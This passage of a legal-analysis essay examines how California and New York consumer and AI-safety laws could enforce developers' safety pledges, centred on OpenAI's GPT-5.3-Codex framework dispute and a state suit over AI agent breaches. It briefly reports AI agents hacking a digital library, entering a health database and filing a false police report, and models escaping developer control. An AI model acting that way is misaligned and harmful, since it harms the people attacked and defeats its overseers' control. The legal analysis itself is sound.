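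The third theory is public nuisance, which is interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Bonta argues that the breaches obstructed the free use of property and that OpenAI's practices endanger anyone with an internet-connected device. He wants the court to order OpenAI to abate the nuisance by fixing its cause. He also cites the nuisance as an unlawful practice under the UCL.

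Courts disagree about how far nuisance law reaches. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance finding against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing its dangers. Oklahoma's highest court took a narrower view in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million judgment against an opioid manufacturer. The California decision helps Bonta, but it concerned paint that was already in people's homes, whereas much of the harm he describes is a risk of future attacks.

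In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI objects that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. It says it has published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misalignment, or model behavior that departs from the company's instructions or goals. It also promises to keep working with Bonta's office.

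The objection that OpenAI is being singled out is somewhat persuasive against the unfairness theory but weak against the deception theory. If no developer knows how to contain such models reliably, a judge may hesitate to call one company's methods unfair, though one could also conclude that nobody should run those tests yet. But if every laboratory has trouble controlling its agents, a company's assurance to the public that its own are under control is even harder to defend.

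### How the count of violations decides the penalty

The UCL's maximum penalty of $2,500 applies to each violation by each defendant, but the law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If the court counts 80 incidents, the maximum is $200,000 per defendant, or $400,000 for the two that Bonta names. If it counts each person OpenAI misled, the maximum for one million users is $2.5 billion per defendant. OpenAI is worth over $850 billion, according to Florida's complaint.

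The right unit for counting violations probably depends on the legal theory. Unsafe tests are naturally counted by incident, while deception concerns statements and the people who received them. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. The count was based on the company's marketing communications, which suggests that a large total is possible if Bonta can prove deception.

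He would still need evidence of how many people OpenAI's statements reached. A technical page about sandboxes has a far smaller audience than an advertisement for ChatGPT. If only 5,000 Californians saw the page and each counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $12.5 million per defendant. The states that challenge OpenAI's consumer marketing could more easily show a large number of violations. Florida claims that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, and one million violations at $10,000 each would come to $10 billion. These figures are maximums, and the actual awards could be far lower.

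Bonta also asks for an injunction, restitution and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations. The injunction may matter most for a company of OpenAI's size, especially if it controls how the company tests its next models. Vinyas calls the injunction request "somewhat underspecified", so its effect would depend on terms that the court or a settlement has yet to set. Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, doubted that the case would move fast enough to have any effect unless Bonta sought a preliminary injunction.

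## Whether state law reaches broken frontier safety pledges

California's suit depends partly on whether OpenAI followed its own policies. An earlier dispute tests that question more clearly, because the policy is public and the two sides disagree mainly about what it means. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's denial in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The Midas Project made its complaint publicly and has not taken it to court.

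### What OpenAI wrote

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" levels and sets safeguards for each. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. If OpenAI uses such a model internally on a large scale, one of the framework's "safeguard guidelines" is to "[r]equire safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". These safeguards, illustrated in Appendix C.2, protect against a model that acts contrary to its developer's wishes, rather than against users who misuse it.

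OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February with a safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In it, OpenAI announced that it was treating a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, "activating the associated safeguards". Much further down, it conceded that it monitored its own staff's use of the model only after the fact. This monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which OpenAI justifies its precautions.

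OpenAI's defense, given in a note in the same section, is that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. According to OpenAI, the framework was meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI told Nolan that proxy tests and its internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

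The framework's wording mostly supports the critics' reading. The phrase "in conjunction with" does appear, but in the neighboring column, which describes the risk. Appendix C.2 also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one of the ways to show that misalignment safeguards are sufficient, with autonomy tests as the evidence. If a model without autonomy needed no such safeguards, OpenAI would have had little reason to include that option. However, a second table lists a misalignment report as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, which suggests that autonomy is the trigger. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from before the dispute, also used "probably" in its summary of the rule, so at least one careful outsider did not find the rule perfectly clear.

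Even on OpenAI's reading, its evidence was thin. OpenAI admitted it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy, and it described the model's hacking results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action over the release has followed.

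### The pledge as a deception claim

If a state had sued over the framework under its UDAP statute, it would have had to choose which kind of statement to challenge, because OpenAI's documents contain several. "We are committed to safely developing" AI is an aspiration and close to puffery. The rule about misalignment safeguards is a promise about future models, though a state could also call it a description of current policy. "Activating the associated safeguards" is a claim of present fact about a product on sale.

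OpenAI's use of defined terms helps the state. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a securities case against General Motors and its driverless car company, Cruise. The judge let investors sue over the claim that the cars had "Level 4" autonomy, a term with a technical definition, but not over the looser phrase "fully driverless". "High" and its safeguards are also defined terms, although OpenAI wrote the definitions itself.

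Promises are harder to challenge than factual claims. In ordinary fraud law, a broken promise counts as fraud only if the speaker never meant to keep it. Consumer regulators have often required less proof than that. In 1998 the FTC accused the web host GeoCities of sharing customers' information in ways it had said it would not, and it has since pursued many other companies for breaking their own privacy policies. Most of those companies had no legal duty to make the promises.

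Lawyers applied the same reasoning to the commitments that OpenAI and six other companies made to the White House in July 2023. These were voluntary, but a company that announces a practice and doesn't follow it may still mislead the public. A case would be difficult because the commitments were broad. They included internal and external testing before release, and OpenAI did test GPT-5.3-Codex itself and give two government institutes early access. The companies also said the commitments would last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, so a defendant could argue that newer laws have already ended them. A state would have a much better case under the framework, which ties a specific safeguard to a specific capability.

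One dispute over an environmental pledge suggests how a court might treat a broken AI safety pledge. In February 2024 New York sued the American arm of the meat company JBS over its pledge to reach net-zero emissions by 2040, alleging that the company had no viable plan to do so. A judge dismissed the first complaint in January 2025 but let the state amend it, and the parties settled that November. JBS agreed to pay $1.1 million toward climate-friendly farming in New York, to describe net zero as a goal rather than a pledge, and to report to the attorney general for three years.

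The JBS settlement shows that a state can get money and changes from a company over a promise whose deadline is 15 years away. But it sets no precedent, and it let JBS keep the target in weaker language. An AI developer could respond to a similar case by changing "require" to "aim for", which would make its pledge more honest but less useful.

In August 2024 the D.C. Court of Appeals revived a suit against Coca-Cola by Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, over the company's sustainability statements, which included targets for recycled packaging. The trial judge had dismissed the suit partly because the statements were aspirational. The appeals court held that aspirational statements can still mislead consumers about what a company is doing, and that judges can consider the overall impression several statements create together. It did not decide whether Coca-Cola had misled anyone,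 and its ruling interpreted the District's own consumer statute, which is unusually broad. Still, the ruling is a good answer to the argument that a pledge about the future can never be deceptive.

#### When the statement became false

New York argued that JBS's pledge was misleading from the start. That argument would be weak against OpenAI, because the company had no model it rated High in cybersecurity when it published the framework in April 2025, and nothing public suggests it planned to ignore the rule.

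A state would do better to argue that OpenAI stopped following the rule but kept it on its website. OpenAI was using GPT-5.3-Codex internally before launch. It described a "large-scale monitoring system" covering all internal use of its Codex coding tool, so the deployment was probably large enough for the rule to apply. OpenAI could answer that it settled on the High rating only shortly before launch, and that it disclosed its interpretation of the rule on launch day.

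The disclosure is OpenAI's best defense, but it may not be enough. A buyer who read only the system card's introduction would learn that OpenAI had activated the safeguards associated with a High rating. The qualification appears on page 29, according to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A judge who considers the overall impression might find that too late. But the introduction also describes the safeguards as a way to disrupt "threat actors", which a reader could take to mean only the safeguards against misuse, and those did exist.

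#### Whether it mattered to buyers

OpenAI says it wrote the framework so that "the public, governments, and our industry peers" could trust it to follow the policy. Customers are part of the public, but few people who pay for a coding tool have read the framework's 21 pages on catastrophic risk. The system card is more closely connected to the sale, since a large company's security team might well read it before giving the model access to the company's code.

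Materiality is probably the hardest element for the state to prove because, as in California's suit, the missing safeguards concerned OpenAI's own systems and not the product it sold. The state's best reply is that federal regulators presume express claims and safety claims to be material. It could also argue that a model that escapes its developer's control can attack the developer's customers too. That argument sounded speculative in February, but less so after the attack on Hugging Face in July.

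#### Conditions and the right to revise

OpenAI calls the framework a "living document" and reserves the right to update it. That protects the company when it changes a rule, but it hadn't changed this one when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It only promised to clarify the wording later. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment. OpenAI did not invoke that clause for GPT-5.3-Codex.

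Another passage is more useful to OpenAI, one under which its leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks", and can act without its internal safety advisers. A careful reader would therefore know that the company could release a model over its advisers' objections, but it is less clear that the reader would expect it to skip a safeguard listed under the word "require". Courts often refuse to let a general disclaimer cancel a specific statement.

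#### Whether it is commercial speech

The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, but it strongly protects contributions to public debate. OpenAI could argue that a framework about catastrophic risk is such a contribution.

In California's leading case, *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state supreme court held 4–3 that Nike's public defense of conditions in its suppliers' factories could be commercial speech, even in press releases and letters. The majority considered whether the speaker was in business, whether the audience included likely customers or people who might influence them, and whether the statements were factual claims about the company's own operations or products. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without ruling on it, and the parties settled. Under this test, OpenAI's system card is almost certainly commercial speech,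 and the rule in its framework probably is too. Its predictions about AI and its views on policy probably aren't.

A state could probably get past a motion to dismiss with a claim like this, especially if it relied on the system card. Winning at trial would be much harder, because OpenAI disclosed the gap itself and the state would have to show that customers cared about it.

### Unfairness, which needs no pledge

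A state could avoid most of these problems by arguing that it was unfair to use GPT-5.3-Codex internally without adequate safeguards, whatever OpenAI had promised. The framework would then be evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk and considered the safeguards necessary.

Four nonprofits took this broader approach in November 2026, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the UCL. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed with Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, alleges that the five developers know they have no reliable way to control their systems. Its examples include AI agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs also quote the companies'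 executives at length on the danger of AI, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

People whose systems an AI agent attacks cannot reasonably avoid the harm, which supports an unfairness claim. How a court would weigh the harms against the benefits is less predictable, because California's appeals courts disagree about the test for unfairness toward consumers. Some balance the harm against the usefulness of the practice, some use a version of the federal test, and others require the plaintiff to tie the claim to a policy in an existing law. The developers can also argue that judges shouldn't use a general business statute to decide how fast an industry may develop. That objection is stronger against a suit whose introduction includes the line "Defendants must be stopped" than against a narrower request, such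 as one to require effective monitoring before a developer uses a High model internally.

Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property, a UCL requirement that voters added in 2004. The state's highest court made this easier for organizations in 2023, when it ruled in the California Medical Association's case against the insurer Aetna. An organization can now qualify by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, but time spent on the lawsuit itself doesn't count. The four nonprofits would therefore need to show, for example, that they moved staff from other work to respond to attacks by AI agents. Each developer could then argue that its own conduct did not cause the expense. The nonprofits' lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, did not have to meet such a requirement when he was New Jersey's attorney general, a post he held until January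 2026.

### When a pledge becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53 requires a developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If the developer doesn't comply, the state need not prove, as it would in a deception claim, that the framework misled anyone, reached a customer or affected a purchase.

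The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages that risk, and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, this exception might protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied. As the law is worded, the exception would not excuse a failure to comply, so a court would still have to decide what the framework required.

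Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, a small sum for OpenAI. The UCL's limit is $2,500 per violation, but a court can count each misled customer as a violation, and the total would pass $1 million at 401. The UCL could therefore lead to a larger penalty, although SB 53 makes a broken pledge easier to prove.

SB 53 is also weak on detecting violations. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to reduce opposition to the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project found its evidence in OpenAI's own system card, but a company that wanted to hide a breach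 could have disclosed less. SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting employees who report violations.

#### The developer chooses which pledge is binding

In February the Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate for OpenAI's framework under SB 53. In its reported reply to the Midas Project, OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the document but not that the law covered it. On 28 May OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which states that it is the company's framework under the California law. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework also includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

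The new document leaves out the rule about misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, and that change probably matters more than the outcome of the February dispute. OpenAI now promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and covers internal use only "in some cases". If it broke the old rule today, it could argue that it had breached only a voluntary policy, not the framework SB 53 requires it to follow. The ban on misleading statements might still apply, because it covers claims about managing catastrophic risk in any document.

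Anthropic made a similar choice earlier. Gallagher writes that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a thinner document for legal compliance and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In February 2026 it dropped that policy's core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher sees this as minimizing legal commitments. A company might reply that it can experiment with stricter rules only if mistakes don't expose it to penalties. Both can be true, and either way the most specific promises fall outside the legal duty.

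The newer framework has already led to a dispute too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that the Midas Project was accusing OpenAI of publishing no risk tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, although the framework sets out tiers for dangers such as loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. The wording gives it a defense, since OpenAI promises in the framework to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". The missing assessment of loss of control is a stronger basis for a challenge, because SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they conduct under their frameworks.

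After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

#### New York and the 2025 agreement

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Developers will have to publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. Pao and colleagues add that developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and regularly send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments, which must not be materially false or misleading. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The confidential summaries may be the most useful part, because the state could compare them with a company's public claims.

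California also has authority over OpenAI through charity law, because a nonprofit foundation controls the company. In September 2025, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, warned OpenAI's board that the safe deployment of AI would be "required and enforced by our respective offices", in a letter published by MLex (2025). The following month, Bonta agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for commitments from the company. One preserves a safety committee at the foundation with the power to halt a release, even if the release falls within the company's own risk thresholds.

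In that agreement, OpenAI made a promise directly to Bonta's office, so he wouldn't need to show that the promise reached customers or mattered to them. But the agreement mainly governs who makes safety decisions. It would help him if OpenAI took away the committee's power, but much less if the committee chose not to use that power on a model like GPT-5.3-Codex.

General consumer law is therefore still the main way to enforce several kinds of pledge:

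- voluntary policies that are stricter than the framework a developer designates under SB 53, including most of the Preparedness Framework
- the 2023 White House commitments, as far as they are still in effect
- pledges by developers too small for SB 53's penalties
- promises about harms below the law's threshold for catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, such as promises about teenagers' safety or privacy.
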